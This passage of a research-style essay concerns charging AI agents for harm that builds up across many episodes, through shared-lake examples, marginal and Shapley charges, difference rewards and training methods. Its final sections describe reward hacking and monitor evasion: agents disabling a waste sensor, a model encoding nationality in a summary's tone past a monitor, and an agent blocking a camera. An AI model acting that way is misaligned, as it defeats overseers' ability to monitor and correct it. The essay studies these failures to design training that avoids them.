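Some harms exist only across multiple episodes. For example, a reviewer who reads one story can't tell whether a thousand other writers have written nearly the same thing.

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence adventure story. About a third worked alone. Some of the others could ask OpenAI's GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and the rest could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had had help.

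Access to one idea raised the stories' scores for novelty by 5.4% and for usefulness by 3.7%. The usefulness score covered how well a story suited its audience and how likely it was to be published. With access to up to five ideas, novelty rose by 8.1% and usefulness by 9.0%. The least creative writers benefited most.

Doshi and Hauser also converted each story into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how close it was to the average of the other stories in its group. On a 100-point scale, similarity rose by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 points with up to five. The scores of the unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points, so the increases equal 10.7% and 8.9% of that range.

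The comparison avoids the problem of the benefits office because it only compares stories within the same group, and each group stands for a population where either everybody or nobody has access to the AI. Doshi and Hauser liken the result to a social dilemma: each writer gains by using AI, but the stories as a whole become less varied. The experiment covered one model and very short stories, and it doesn't show whether readers would notice the similarity.

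Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, asked how the loss grows as more people use the same AI. They define diversity as the average difference between two answers picked at random. If a share x of people use the AI, both answers come from users with probability x², so

D(x) = (1 − x)² × D(unaided) + x² × D(aided) + 2x(1 − x) × D(mixed)

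where the three terms on the right are the average differences between two unaided answers, two aided answers, and one of each. Suppose these are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.6. The formula then simplifies to 0.6 − 0.4x², which has the same squared term as the damage to the lake. The first tenth of the population to adopt the AI reduces diversity by 0.004 and the last tenth by 0.076, or 19 times as much. A developer who tested the AI on a tenth of its users would see almost no loss.

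Nguyen and colleagues had people write short stories or propose scientific hypotheses, such as why the stars might be disappearing one by one. They simulated AI adoption by mixing answers from separate groups, so they didn't observe people choosing whether to use AI. As adoption increased, quality generally rose and diversity generally fell, most steeply when users copied the AI's answer. When the AI only supplied ideas and people wrote the final text, full adoption made the stories slightly less diverse than unaided ones but made the hypotheses more diverse. Using five models and a range of personas instead of one model also helped preserve diversity in most settings.

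Developers can test before release whether a model is likely to make people's ideas less diverse. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, compared the diversity of a model's own outputs with that of answers from unaided people. They tested three models on stories, advertising slogans and unusual uses for everyday objects, and every model was less diverse than people on every task. GPT-5.4's slogans for a new smartphone were only 18% as diverse as people's. When the researchers prompted it to write as people with various personalities, that rose to about 93%. Fifty outputs per task were enough for a stable estimate, partly because they form 1,225 pairs to compare. The test may overstate the eventual loss, because people select and edit what a model gives them.

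### Chess openings and scientific topics

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study from outside the laboratory, by Riedl and Bogert, of 52,000 chess players who used AI analysis tools. The feedback improved their play, but players across the platform converged on similar openings.

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, analyzed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Yet samples of papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than samples of other papers, and scientists' follow-on engagement with one another was 22% lower. Research that used AI was concentrated in areas with plenty of data.

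The 4.63% doesn't measure how much science as a whole has narrowed. Only 0.75% of the papers used AI, and a narrow set of papers can still widen the total range of topics if it covers new ones. The scientists also chose whether to use AI, and most of the evidence concerns older methods, not chatbots.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) scored more than a million publications one at a time for creativity, measured by novelty and citations. Papers that used AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth. This seems to contradict the earlier conclusion, but as with the short stories, each paper that used AI can be more creative than average while the collection covers less ground.

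### Summaries of many conversations

Experiments test for harms that someone already suspects. To find unexpected harms, developers can look for patterns in logs of ordinary use, though reading millions of private conversations would be impractical and intrusive.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built for this purpose. A language model summarizes each conversation, leaving out private details. The system groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title and description. The system then discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations, the system assigned 94% to the right category.

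Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together to abuse the service, and removed them.

Privacy limits what such a system can show. Discarding small groups protects individuals but can hide a harm that is just beginning, so in safety investigations Anthropic keeps them and restricts access to the results. The protections may also fail. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how private information could still be extracted from these summaries.

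Clio would have other gaps even if its summaries were perfect. Tamkin and colleagues point out that it can miss misuse spread across several companies' models and isn't useful for finding a single extreme case. Their published results also exclude business customers and software that calls the model directly, which is how many agents run. Safety investigations include some of that direct traffic, but not from certain organizations whose agreements prevent Anthropic from keeping their data.

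For cumulative harm, Clio's most important limitation is that it analyzes conversations and not their effects. If ten AI companies' agents load 80 million pages a day from a small retailer's website, 8 million per company, each company's log contains only a tenth of the page loads, and none records that the site has become very slow. The retailer's server log contains all 80 million. Records kept by the people affected generally have this advantage, and Schmitz and colleagues relied on them to study the flooding of government services.

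However, the retailer's log may not show which company's agents made a request, or whether the task was worth the load. The AI companies have that information, so assigning an agent its share of the damage requires records from both them and the retailer.

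## How much of the total harm should a single episode be charged?

Suppose the records from both sides exist, and everyone agrees on how much damage all the episodes did together. The developer still has to decide how much of that damage to deduct from each episode's reward. The deduction should lead the agent to run only the episodes whose benefits justify their harm, but the amount that does this may differ from the episode's fair share of the damage.

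The candidates lead to very different results at the original lake, where 2,000 rinsing episodes are possible, each is worth 1.5, and the damage is 0.001 times the square of the total discharge. Assume that agents keep starting episodes until the charge would exceed 1.5.

### Three charges for the same lake

As before, if each episode is charged 0.001, the harm it would do alone in a clean lake, then all 2,000 episodes run and the net loss is 1,000.

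The developer could instead charge each episode an equal share of the actual damage. With Q episodes, that share is

0.001 × Q² / Q = 0.001 × Q

The charge reaches 1.5 at 1,500 episodes. At that point the total benefit and the total damage to the lake are both 2,250, so the net benefit is zero. Gordon's fishing boats also ended up with no net benefit.

A charge equal to marginal damage covers what the latest episode adds, given all the others:

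0.001 × Q² − 0.001 × (Q − 1)² = 0.001 × (2Q − 1)

The 750th episode pays 1.499 and runs. The 751st would pay 1.501, so it doesn't.

| Charge on each episode | Episodes that run | Benefits | Damage | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm measured alone | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | −1,000 |
| Equal share of the total | 1,500 | 2,250 | 2,250 | 0 |
| Marginal damage | 750 | 1,125 | 562.5 | 562.5 |

The net result is best at 750 episodes. Charging each episode an equal share of the harm allows too many, because each new episode also raises the share charged to all the others. When 1,000 episodes are running, one more is charged 1.001 and raises the charge on each of the other 1,000 by 0.001, so its own charge covers only about half of the harm it adds.

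Economists call a charge equal to the marginal damage done to others a Pigouvian tax. In *Cognitive Debt*, Meng (2026) derives one for AI use from a theoretical model in which people who let AI reason for them gradually lose the ability to check its work. Greater reliance makes a crisis more likely and more severe, so expected losses grow faster than reliance does. The best tax in the model therefore depends on how much the whole economy relies on AI. In the lake example, the right charge also depends on total use, and the marginal charge rises from about 0.2 with 100 episodes to 2 with 1,000. A developer who set the charge during a 100-episode pilot and kept it at 1,000 episodes would be charging a tenth of the right amount.

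The marginal charge also requires a good estimate of the damage, and on this lake it is much safer to guess too high than too low. If the developer's estimate is half the true figure, 1,500 episodes run and the net result falls to zero, no better than with the equal share. If the estimate is twice the true figure, only 375 episodes run, but the net result is still about 422.

### Fair shares and the Shapley value

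At 1.499 per episode, the marginal charges for 750 episodes add up to about 1,124, almost exactly twice the damage. The total is too high because each pair of discharges adds 0.002 of damage that removing either one would prevent, so the full 0.002 is included in the charge for both.

The developer could avoid this by charging episodes in order of arrival, each for the damage it adds to the lake at that moment. These charges add up to exactly 562.5, but the first episode pays 0.001 and the last pays 1.499 for identical discharges. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, removes the advantage of coming early:

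Shapley charge = average, over every possible order, of the damage an episode adds when it arrives

An episode comes after any given other episode in half of the orders, so on average it is charged half of the 0.002 for each pair that includes it. With 750 episodes, it is charged 0.001 for its own discharge and 749 × 0.001 for its pairs, a total of 0.75, which is the same as the equal share.

The Shapley value is fair in that episodes with the same effects are charged the same, an episode that never adds damage is charged nothing, and the charges add up to the damage. A factory that discharged two units would pay twice as much as a factory that discharged one. This makes it a sensible way to divide the bill for a cleanup after the season. But as an incentive, it has the same fault as the equal share. At a charge of 0.75, the next episode looks well worth running, so agents continue until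 1,500 have run.

The surplus from the marginal charge doesn't matter in training, where a penalty is a number that the algorithm subtracts from a score. If companies paid the charge in money, they might object to paying for the damage twice. An authority could return the surplus in sums that don't depend on how much each company discharges, which would preserve the incentive to discharge less.

The factor of two applies only to damage that grows with the square of the total. If damage is proportional to the total, the marginal charges add up to exactly the damage, and if damage levels off, they add up to less. For example, when a thousand instances have published someone's address, deleting one copy restores no privacy, so the marginal charge on each instance is about zero even though the leak did 50 units of harm.

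### Difference rewards

Around 2000, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, researchers at NASA, worked on how to reward many learning agents so that each one serves the group by pursuing its own score. Their answer is now known as the difference reward:

difference reward for agent i = G(all agents) − G(all agents except i)

where G is the outcome for the whole group. They called an early version the "wonderful life utility," after the film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him.

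At the lake, G is 1.5Q − 0.001Q². Taking one episode away leaves 1.5(Q − 1) − 0.001(Q − 1)², and the difference between the two is

1.5 − 0.001 × (2Q − 1)

The difference reward is the episode's benefit minus its marginal damage. It is 0.001 for the 750th episode, −0.001 for the 751st, and −2.499 for an episode if all 2,000 run. Armstrong and Levinstein's indifferent AIs also compare the world with and without themselves, but they leave the other AIs out of both worlds, whereas the difference reward keeps them in.

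Because G(all agents except i) doesn't depend on what agent i does, anything that raises the agent's difference reward raises G by the same amount. The developer could create the same incentive by rewarding every agent with G itself, but the agents would find it much harder to learn from. Suppose 1,500 episodes run each season, give or take 20. That variation alone moves G by about 30, while one agent's decision moves it by 1.5.

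Difference rewards don't determine which agents should hold back. If all 2,000 run, each gets −2.499 and has a reason to stop. If they all stop, any one of them could get 1.499 by starting again. Agents that all react at once may keep switching between all running and all stopping. They can avoid this by deciding one after another or by choosing at random. If each agent runs with a probability of 37.5%, about 750 episodes run, and the expected net result is 562.0, half a unit below the best possible.

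### Charging for damage that comes later

The waste in the lake does its damage within the season, but much of the carbon dioxide from a power plant stays in the atmosphere for centuries. Governments put a price on the resulting harm with the social cost of carbon, which is the damage that one more ton of carbon dioxide does over all future years, expressed in today's money:

social cost = sum over years t of (extra damage in year t) / (1 + r)ᵗ

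The social cost of carbon is a marginal charge, because economists estimate it by running a model of the climate and the economy with and without a small extra amount of emissions. A difference reward similarly compares the lake with and without one episode.

The result depends heavily on the discount rate r, which reduces the weight of later damage. At 1.5% a year, $1,000 of damage in 100 years counts as $226 today. At 2% it counts as $138, at 3% as $52, and at 7% as about $1. In 2023 the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency estimated the cost of a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 at $120 with a 2.5% rate, $190 with 2%, and $340 with 1.5%. Better climate science can't settle which rate to use, because the choice is partly an ethical judgment about how much the welfare of later generations should count.

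At $190 a ton, the 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide that Google reports for a median Gemini prompt cost about six millionths of a dollar, and a billion such prompts cost about $5,700. One of Hausfather's agent prompts, at 150 watt-hours and Google's location-based emissions rate, costs about a cent. We can add these charges together because even a billion prompts barely change the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, so each ton does nearly the same damage as the one before. We can't add the charges for the lake this way, because the agents themselves supply most of the waste.

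Climate harm can also be assigned by average. Gesang, in *Utilitarianism and Heuristics*, discusses a method that divides a person's emissions by total emissions and multiplies the result by the total harm of climate change. Gesang points out that the method ignores how likely the effects are, so it isn't an expected-utility analysis. It also assigns the same harm to every ton, which understates the harm of the latest tons if each additional ton does more damage than the one before.

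Researchers have built a charge for later effects into the reward of a learning agent too. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, add a term at the end of an episode for how well others can be expected to do from the state the agent leaves behind. Leaving out discounting, the agent's total is

α₁ × own reward + α₂ × expected future reward of others

The weights α₁ and α₂, called caring coefficients, set how much the agent counts itself and others. "Others" can include natural processes, such as a waterway. The test world has a factory with only one key, so where the agent leaves the key matters to the next worker.

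For the lake, the forecast in the second term has to include everyone else who will discharge waste. If it leaves them out, the episode is again charged 0.001. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also describe a variant that counts only losses compared with the starting state. It gives no credit for leaving a lake cleaner than before, though an agent could still cancel out some damage by doing enough good afterward.

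Because the charge comes at the end, an agent might avoid it by never finishing the episode. The best policy provably finishes if every step has a negative reward, later rewards count in full, and the agent can finish.

### Thresholds and Kagan's chickens

Sometimes damage comes all at once. Suppose another lake can absorb 999 units of waste without harm, but the thousandth kills the fish and does 4,000 of damage. If 2,000 episodes run, the fish still die when any one of them is removed. The marginal charge on each is therefore zero, nobody has a reason to stop, and the season again ends with a net loss of 1,000. If only 999 run, the next one would be charged the full 4,000, so nobody starts it. Difference rewards allow either outcome.

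The equal share works better here. With 2,000 episodes, each is charged 2 for a benefit of 1.5, so agents drop out until 999 remain and the charge disappears.

But equal shares can misdirect agents in other cases. The philosopher Shelly Kagan (2011) cites an objection by Derek Parfit. Suppose five people together save 25 lives, although four would have been enough. Equal shares credit each person with five lives. By this measure, the fifth person would do better to join the group than to save someone else who will otherwise die. An AI agent that received an equal share of a team's reward could similarly choose to join a task that needs no more help instead of doing a useful one alone.

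Kagan defends a charge based on expected effects. In the central example, a butcher sells chickens and orders another crate of 25 each time 25 have been sold. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 leads to the raising and slaughter of 25 more birds. A shopper who doesn't know how many have been sold has a 1 in 25 chance of causing the order:

1/25 × 25 chickens = 1 chicken

The expected effect is the same as if the butcher had ordered one bird per sale. More generally, if n people do total harm B for a total benefit g, and any of them is equally likely to trigger the harm, the expected value of each act is

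(g − B) / n

This is negative whenever the harm exceeds the benefit, even though most of the acts do no harm. In *Why Should We Try to Be Sustainable?*, Nye describes the same approach to environmental damage, where a small risk of causing great harm can outweigh an act's expected benefits.

How much harm an episode should be charged depends on what the decision-maker knows. Kagan imagines a light on the counter that turns yellow after 24 sales and is otherwise green. A purchase does no harm while the light is green, but causes the suffering of 25 birds when it is yellow. An agent that can read the lake's level is like a shopper who can see the light.

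The philosopher Mark Budolfson objects that real shoppers have no good reason to assume a chance of 1 in 25. Shops throw away unsold food and suppliers hold stock, so small changes in sales may never affect how much farms produce. A shopper's expected effect could then be far below the average effect. Alastair Norcross, who has defended similar calculations, replies that such objections do not undermine them.

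A numerical example shows when the expected effect differs from the average. Suppose the total number of episodes follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100, and crossing a single threshold does 1,000 of damage. One more episode makes a difference only if the others stop exactly one short, so

expected charge ≈ damage × probability of landing exactly at the threshold

If the threshold is at the expected total, that probability is about 0.004, and the charge is about 4. If the threshold is four standard deviations from the expected total, the charge is about 0.0013, about 3,000 times smaller. An equal share among 10,000 episodes would be 0.1, far too low in the first case and far too high in the second.

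If there were instead a trigger at every 25 units, a spread of 100 would make any position between two triggers about equally likely, and Kagan's 1 in 25 would be right. Budolfson's objection is stronger when there are few triggers and people know they are far from all of them.

The charge can also be 0.0013 both when disaster is very unlikely, with the threshold four standard deviations above the expected total, and when it is almost certain, with the threshold four below. In the second case, the charge is tiny because holding back in a single episode would not prevent the disaster. Hundreds of agents would have to hold back together, but the charge gives each of them little reason to.

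Estimates of the danger may also fall as the danger grows. In Meng's model, people judge the risk of a crisis by how often they have seen one, so each quiet period lowers their estimate while their growing reliance on AI raises the true risk. If they give the latest period a weight of 10%, ten quiet periods in a row reduce their estimate by about 65%. A charge based on past disasters would likewise fall as the agents approached the threshold. Meng notes that people who understood how the risk arises wouldn't necessarily make this mistake.

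### The harmless torturers

The argument from expected effects works only if at least one act makes a difference. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit described a case in which no single act seems to make a difference. A thousand torturers each press a button that slightly increases the current to each of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the effect of one press, but together the torturers cause severe pain.

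Kagan discusses a version with one victim and a thousand switches, each controlled by a different person. The victim can't tell whether 777 or 778 switches are on. One response is that each switch does real harm, but too little to notice. Kagan finds this more plausible for pollution, where a toxin might harm people without their feeling it, than for pain, since it is hard to make sense of an increase in pain that nobody can feel.

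Kagan argues that no such case is possible. If the victim reports no pain with every switch off and agony with every switch on, some switch must be the first to change the report. Each person then has a small chance of controlling that switch, and the expected-effect argument applies again. The philosopher Julia Nefsky replies that the boundary between less pain and more pain may be vague, like the boundary between a few grains of sand and a heap. If it is, there need not be a single switch that makes the pain worse, even if the victim's report changes at some point.

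Parfit thought an act could be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. His view implies that the torturers act wrongly, but it doesn't determine how much of the total harm to charge to each act. In the lake case, it would make every discharge wrong, including the first 750, which are worth making.

A developer can set a charge without settling this dispute. If 100 more switches cause a measurable increase in pain, dividing that increase by 100 gives the average per switch. The developer would have to charge each episode its average share even when the harm of one episode is too small to detect, and so couldn't use a cutoff that hides small harms.

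### Charging the policy instead of the act

The people at the switches decide separately, but a training update changes every instance of a model at once, so the developer is choosing how all the copies will act. The developer's influence is causal, so the argument doesn't require the copies to reason superrationally about one another, or anyone to accept evidential decision theory.

The charge per episode can be very different when we judge the whole policy instead of one more episode. In the earlier example where the threshold is four standard deviations above the expected total, one more episode is charged 0.0013. If an update made the agents run 400 more episodes, each worth 0.5, the expected total would rise to the threshold, and the chance of disaster would rise from about 0.003% to 50%. Expected damage would increase by 500, or 1.25 for each added episode. A developer who still charged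 0.0013 per episode would approve the update, although its benefit of 200 is less than the added damage.

Identical copies can also make the marginal charge too strict. Suppose only 1,000 rinsing episodes are possible at the original lake, and the copies all act the same way because they all see the same information. If they all run, the total benefit is 1,500 and the total damage is 1,000. But the marginal charge on each episode is 1.999, which is more than its benefit of 1.5, so all the copies would stop and the net gain of 500 would be lost. When the choice is between all and none, the right charge is an equal share of the damage, which is 1 per episode.

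The developer can do better by having some of the copies run, rather than all or none. If each copy runs with a probability of 75%, or only while the lake holds less than 750 units, the result is the best possible or close to it. Once such policies are available, the marginal charge is again the right guide.

A developer's control ends with its own agents. Suppose several companies share the original lake, and each sets its number of episodes to get the most benefit after paying an equal share of the damage for every unit it discharges. A company with many agents takes into account that more discharges raise the charge on all of its own, but it ignores the cost to the others. With n equal companies, the total settles at

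1,500 × n / (n + 1)

| Companies | Episodes in total | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 750 | 562.5 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 5 | 1,250 | 312.5 |
| 20 | about 1,430 | about 100 |

A single company makes the best choice even under the equal share, because it pays for all the damage. As the number of companies grows, the number of episodes approaches 1,500 and the net benefit approaches zero, the same result as with separate agents.

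Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to treat its answers as policies. In one example, 1,000 people ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. Most are probably curious or want to stay safe, and the information is easy to find, so Claude should probably answer. Claude should be more hesitant to give step-by-step instructions for making such a gas. Some requests are acceptable even if most of the people making them mean harm, because the possible damage is small or the other people benefit a lot. The constitution also says that thinking in terms of policies can help when someone splits a harmful task into pieces that each look innocent.

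The constitution also applies this reasoning to effects on society. Because Claude talks with so many people, nudging them toward its own views could have a much larger effect than one person doing the same, and could make people's views more alike. A lie that seems harmless in one conversation could damage trust in all the others. The benefits of helping also add up across conversations, and the constitution warns that refusing to help is never automatically safe.

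Claude still can't learn how much waste is already in the lake by imagining other conversations. One reason the constitution gives for Claude to follow Anthropic's more specific guidelines is that the company can see patterns across many interactions, so a guideline could include that amount. The constitution describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and acknowledges that Claude may not always do so.

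Policy-level judgment can be harsh on individuals. An agent might refuse to file someone's valid benefits claim because too many other people have claimed that week. The amount of harm attributed to one episode doesn't determine whether the claimant should have to give way to the other applicants.

A uniform policy also loses value when tasks differ in worth. Suppose half of the 2,000 rinsing episodes are worth 2 and the other half are worth 1. If every copy runs with a probability of 37.5%, the expected net result is still about 562, because the average value is 1.5. If every copy compares the value of its own task with the marginal charge, only the 1,000 episodes worth 2 run, and the net result is 1,000.

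## How can training on short episodes be made to respond to that charge?

An agent can compare a task's value with the marginal charge only if it is given the charge or has learned to act as if it were. The charge depends on how many other episodes run, and training on single episodes provides no information about that number. The developer therefore has to make the reward depend on the total.

### A price that follows the total

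A constrained decision process is a reinforcement learning problem in which the agent must keep some cost below a limit while it maximizes reward. The limit usually applies to the average episode. Brantley, Dudík and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings*, also consider a budget B that has to last for all K episodes together. They turn it back into a limit per episode:

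average cost of an episode ≤ B / K

One episode may exceed this amount if others stay below it. Their algorithm aims slightly below the budget, so that chance variation is unlikely to push the total over it. At the lake, a budget of 750 units over 2,000 possible episodes allows an average discharge of 0.375 units per episode. But the developer has to know K, the number of episodes, in advance. If 4,000 rinsing tasks come up, the same policy discharges 1,500 units, twice the budget.

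Instead of dividing the budget in advance, the developer can charge for each unit and adjust the charge after every batch of episodes. Each episode's score is R − λc, where c is its cost, and the update rule is

next λ = λ + η × (C − B), but never below zero

C is the total cost of the whole fleet (all instances of the agent) in that batch, B is the limit on that total, and η (eta) sets the size of the adjustment. In an ordinary per-episode penalty λ stays fixed, but here it rises when the fleet exceeds the limit and falls when the fleet stays under it. λ settles at a shadow price, which is the extra reward that raising the limit by one unit would allow. *CLAUSE* (2025) applies such prices to a system of language-model agents and interprets the price of a token as the accuracy that one more token would add.

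Suppose the values of the 2,000 rinsing tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 3, and the developer wants at most 800 discharges a season. Agents run every task worth more than the charge λ, so they run 2,000 × (1 − λ/3) tasks. The table starts with λ at zero and compares η = 0.001 with η = 0.0025.

| Season | Price, small η | Discharges | Price, large η | Discharges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
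| 2 | 1.20 | 1,200 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.60 | 933 | 1.00 | 1,333 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 844 | 2.33 | 444 |
| 5 | 1.78 | 815 | 1.44 | 1,037 |

With the small η, the price approaches 1.80, at which exactly 800 tasks run, but the fleet still discharges almost 1,800 units too many over the first four seasons. With the large η, the fleet swings between discharging too much and too little. The developer needs a way to measure the total discharge and a sensible limit, but doesn't need to know the damage curve.

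The policy also takes time to respond to a new charge, which makes overshooting more likely. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) explain that the usual rule for setting the charge only adds up past excesses over the limit, so the charge keeps rising until the agent is back within the limit, and by then it is too high. They added one term for the current excess and another for how fast it is changing, which damped the swings and greatly reduced violations.

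Exceeding the limit in some rounds may be acceptable. *Trading Regret for Efficiency* (2011) introduced methods that have to meet a limit only over the whole run, so rounds below the limit can offset rounds above it. According to *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024), the original method kept the summed excess over T rounds to the order of T^(3/4), and a later one kept it to a constant. Ignoring constant factors, the original method could exceed the limit by 1,000 units in total over 10,000 rounds, or an average of 0.1 per round. This suits carbon dioxide emissions, where the total over years matters, but not pollution in a lake, where one bad week can kill the fish.

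Other researchers treat the budget as a supply that can run out. In *Bandits with Knapsacks* (2013), a learner repeatedly chooses among options whose rewards and resource use it doesn't know at first, until it exhausts a resource. The algorithm gives each resource a weight and favors options with the most reward relative to their weighted resource use. *Bandits with Replenishable Knapsacks* (2023) allows budgets to refill, and its algorithm does nothing whenever less than one unit of any resource remains. This keeps the budget from falling below zero, but it could still leave a fishery so empty that it hardly regrows. To prevent this in the lake that holds 100 tons of fish, a developer could count only the fish above 50 tons as the budget.

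Recent work on language models uses the same mathematics for other budgets. *UtilityBench* (2026) considers a model that sometimes refuses questions it could have answered, which then need handling elsewhere. It proves that a shared budget for such refusals across all queries is equivalent to a fixed penalty per refusal. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) sets penalties to limit how often single runs exceed their own budgets. This limit applies per episode, so it doesn't control the total for a fleet of unknown size.

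A price that worked in training can be wrong after deployment. If the number of tasks doubles to 4,000 and the agents still act as if the price were 1.80, they discharge 1,600 units, which is twice the limit and does four times the damage. The right price would now be 2.40. The developer could train agents to read the current price as an input, but somebody would have to keep updating it. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026), which trains agents to manage a mobile network, updates prices after each training episode. In deployment, it doesn't rely on those prices and instead blocks any action that the remaining energy budget can't cover.

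The charge also applies only to one developer's agents. If B is a limit for the whole lake and a rival starts discharging 500 units, the charge rises until the developer's own fleet is discharging only 300.

A fixed price gives an agent trained on single episodes no reason to plan for later ones, because it can't gain from changing next season's price. But it can gain immediately from a lower meter reading. If the sensor misses waste that leaves the factory slowly, the agent may learn to discharge waste slowly.

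### Training all the copies as one group

If every rinsing task is worth 1.5, as in the original example, a price can't separate them. Below 1.5 they all run, and above it none do. The developer can instead train a policy that runs each task with probability p, which gives an expected result for the season of about

3,000p − 4,000p²

The benefits are 2,000p tasks at 1.5 each, and the damage is 0.001 × (2,000p)². As before, the best value of p is 0.375.

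Training on single episodes in a clean lake pushes p toward 1. Suppose the developer instead simulates a whole season with all 2,000 copies and rewards every copy with the group's net result. The slope of the formula is 3,000 − 8,000p, which is −1,000 at p = 0.5, so training should lower p.

The algorithm has no access to the formula, so it estimates the slope from samples. At p = 0.5, a policy-gradient method adds twice a copy's reward to the estimate if that copy ran, and subtracts twice its reward if it didn't. Using the group total as each copy's reward gives the correct slope on average, because seasons in which a particular copy runs turn out slightly worse. But the estimate is noisy, because every copy's update also includes random variation from the other 1,999.

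| Reward for each copy | Average estimate of the slope | Typical error from one season | Seasons needed for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group total | −1,000 | about 45,000 | about 200,000 |
| Group total minus its usual value | −1,000 | about 1,400 | about 200 |
| Difference reward | −1,000 | about 110 | 1 or 2 |

The difference reward removes most of the noise because the part it subtracts includes the other agents' good or bad luck. In *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020) prove that, for a close variant, this subtraction leaves the average gradient unchanged. The advantage grows with the size of the group, since a derivation in *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) shows that noise under a group reward increases roughly in proportion to the number of agents.

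*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) tested the idea on small language models that each propose an answer to a math problem. A router then picks one of the answers. With nine agents, the models learned faster from a signal based on each agent's contribution than from the group reward, and training tolerated twice the learning rate. With three agents, the training runs showed no clear difference.

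They also prove that rewarding only the chosen agent is biased. If two agents both have the right answer and the router picks one of them 80% of the time, that agent receives an average reward of 0.8, although removing it would change nothing. Giving a rinsing episode full credit for its clean parts and no penalty for the shared damage is similarly biased.

To compute a difference reward, the developer has to know what would have happened without one agent. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) can work this out in *The Trace Is the State* because their teams of language-model agents communicate only through recorded text. They return to a point in the record, replace one message and run the rest again. With four reruns per message, their ranking of alternative messages correlated at 0.69 with a more thorough reference, compared with 0.29 for a model trained to predict the values. The reruns can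 take a lot of computation, and *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) looks for comparisons that take less. Reruns are also not guaranteed to show what would have happened if the outcome depends on something outside the record. A real lake, for example, can't be returned to an earlier state, so the developer has to simulate one.

Any error in the simulation then becomes part of the policy. If the simulated damage is half the true damage, training settles at p = 0.75, and the real net result is zero. The net result is also zero if the simulation is accurate but 4,000 tasks come up after deployment, because at p = 0.375 the agents make 1,500 discharges. If another company's agents discharge 500 units, the best p for the developer's 2,000 tasks falls to 0.125, but its agents will continue at 0.375 until somebody retrains them.

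Group training also brings back some incentives that myopic training removes. The incentivized episode is now the whole season, since a copy's reward depends on what happens to the others later. If one copy disables the waste sensor in the first week, the measured result improves for the rest of the season, and training reinforces disabling the sensor. The difference reward reinforces it too, because without that copy the sensor would still be on.

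### Foresight from an overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, designed a training method to avoid plans like the one with the sensor. Each step earns

immediate reward + approval

and training maximizes only this sum, without passing any later reward back to earlier steps. Approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The overseer may consult forecasts, research or the agent's own explanation, but not the step's actual results. An action that prepares a later trick therefore gains nothing unless the overseer thinks it is a good idea.

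Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests that weak programs could pass. The model trained with MONA scored lower in training but wrote programs that did better on independent tests.

In another setting, a model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, and a monitor didn't catch it. The model trained with MONA did about as well as it could without using nationality.

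The penalty for mentioning nationality may not be why the model hid it. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded such mentions instead, and the model still hid the information. But the experiment shows that an agent can satisfy a monitor while continuing to do what the monitor was meant to prevent, and an agent with a waste meter might do the same.

The third setting was a simple grid world where an agent could block a camera and then score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the released data that ordinary training produced this trick 91.5% of the time and MONA never did. Heath then replaced the exact approval values with a learned predictor. The best version still never used the trick but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the original. Heath trained for at most a few thousand steps instead of about a million,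 so longer training might narrow the gap.

An overseer who sees only one episode can't judge the total harm across episodes. At the lake, the overseer should subtract a discharge's marginal charge from its approval. An overseer who considers the episode alone will subtract 0.001, but one with a forecast of 750 discharges will subtract 1.499. MONA lets the overseer include this charge in the approval, but someone still has to forecast what all the other agents will do. The overseer can safely look at the lake's level before the episode, since the agent's next action can't have changed it.

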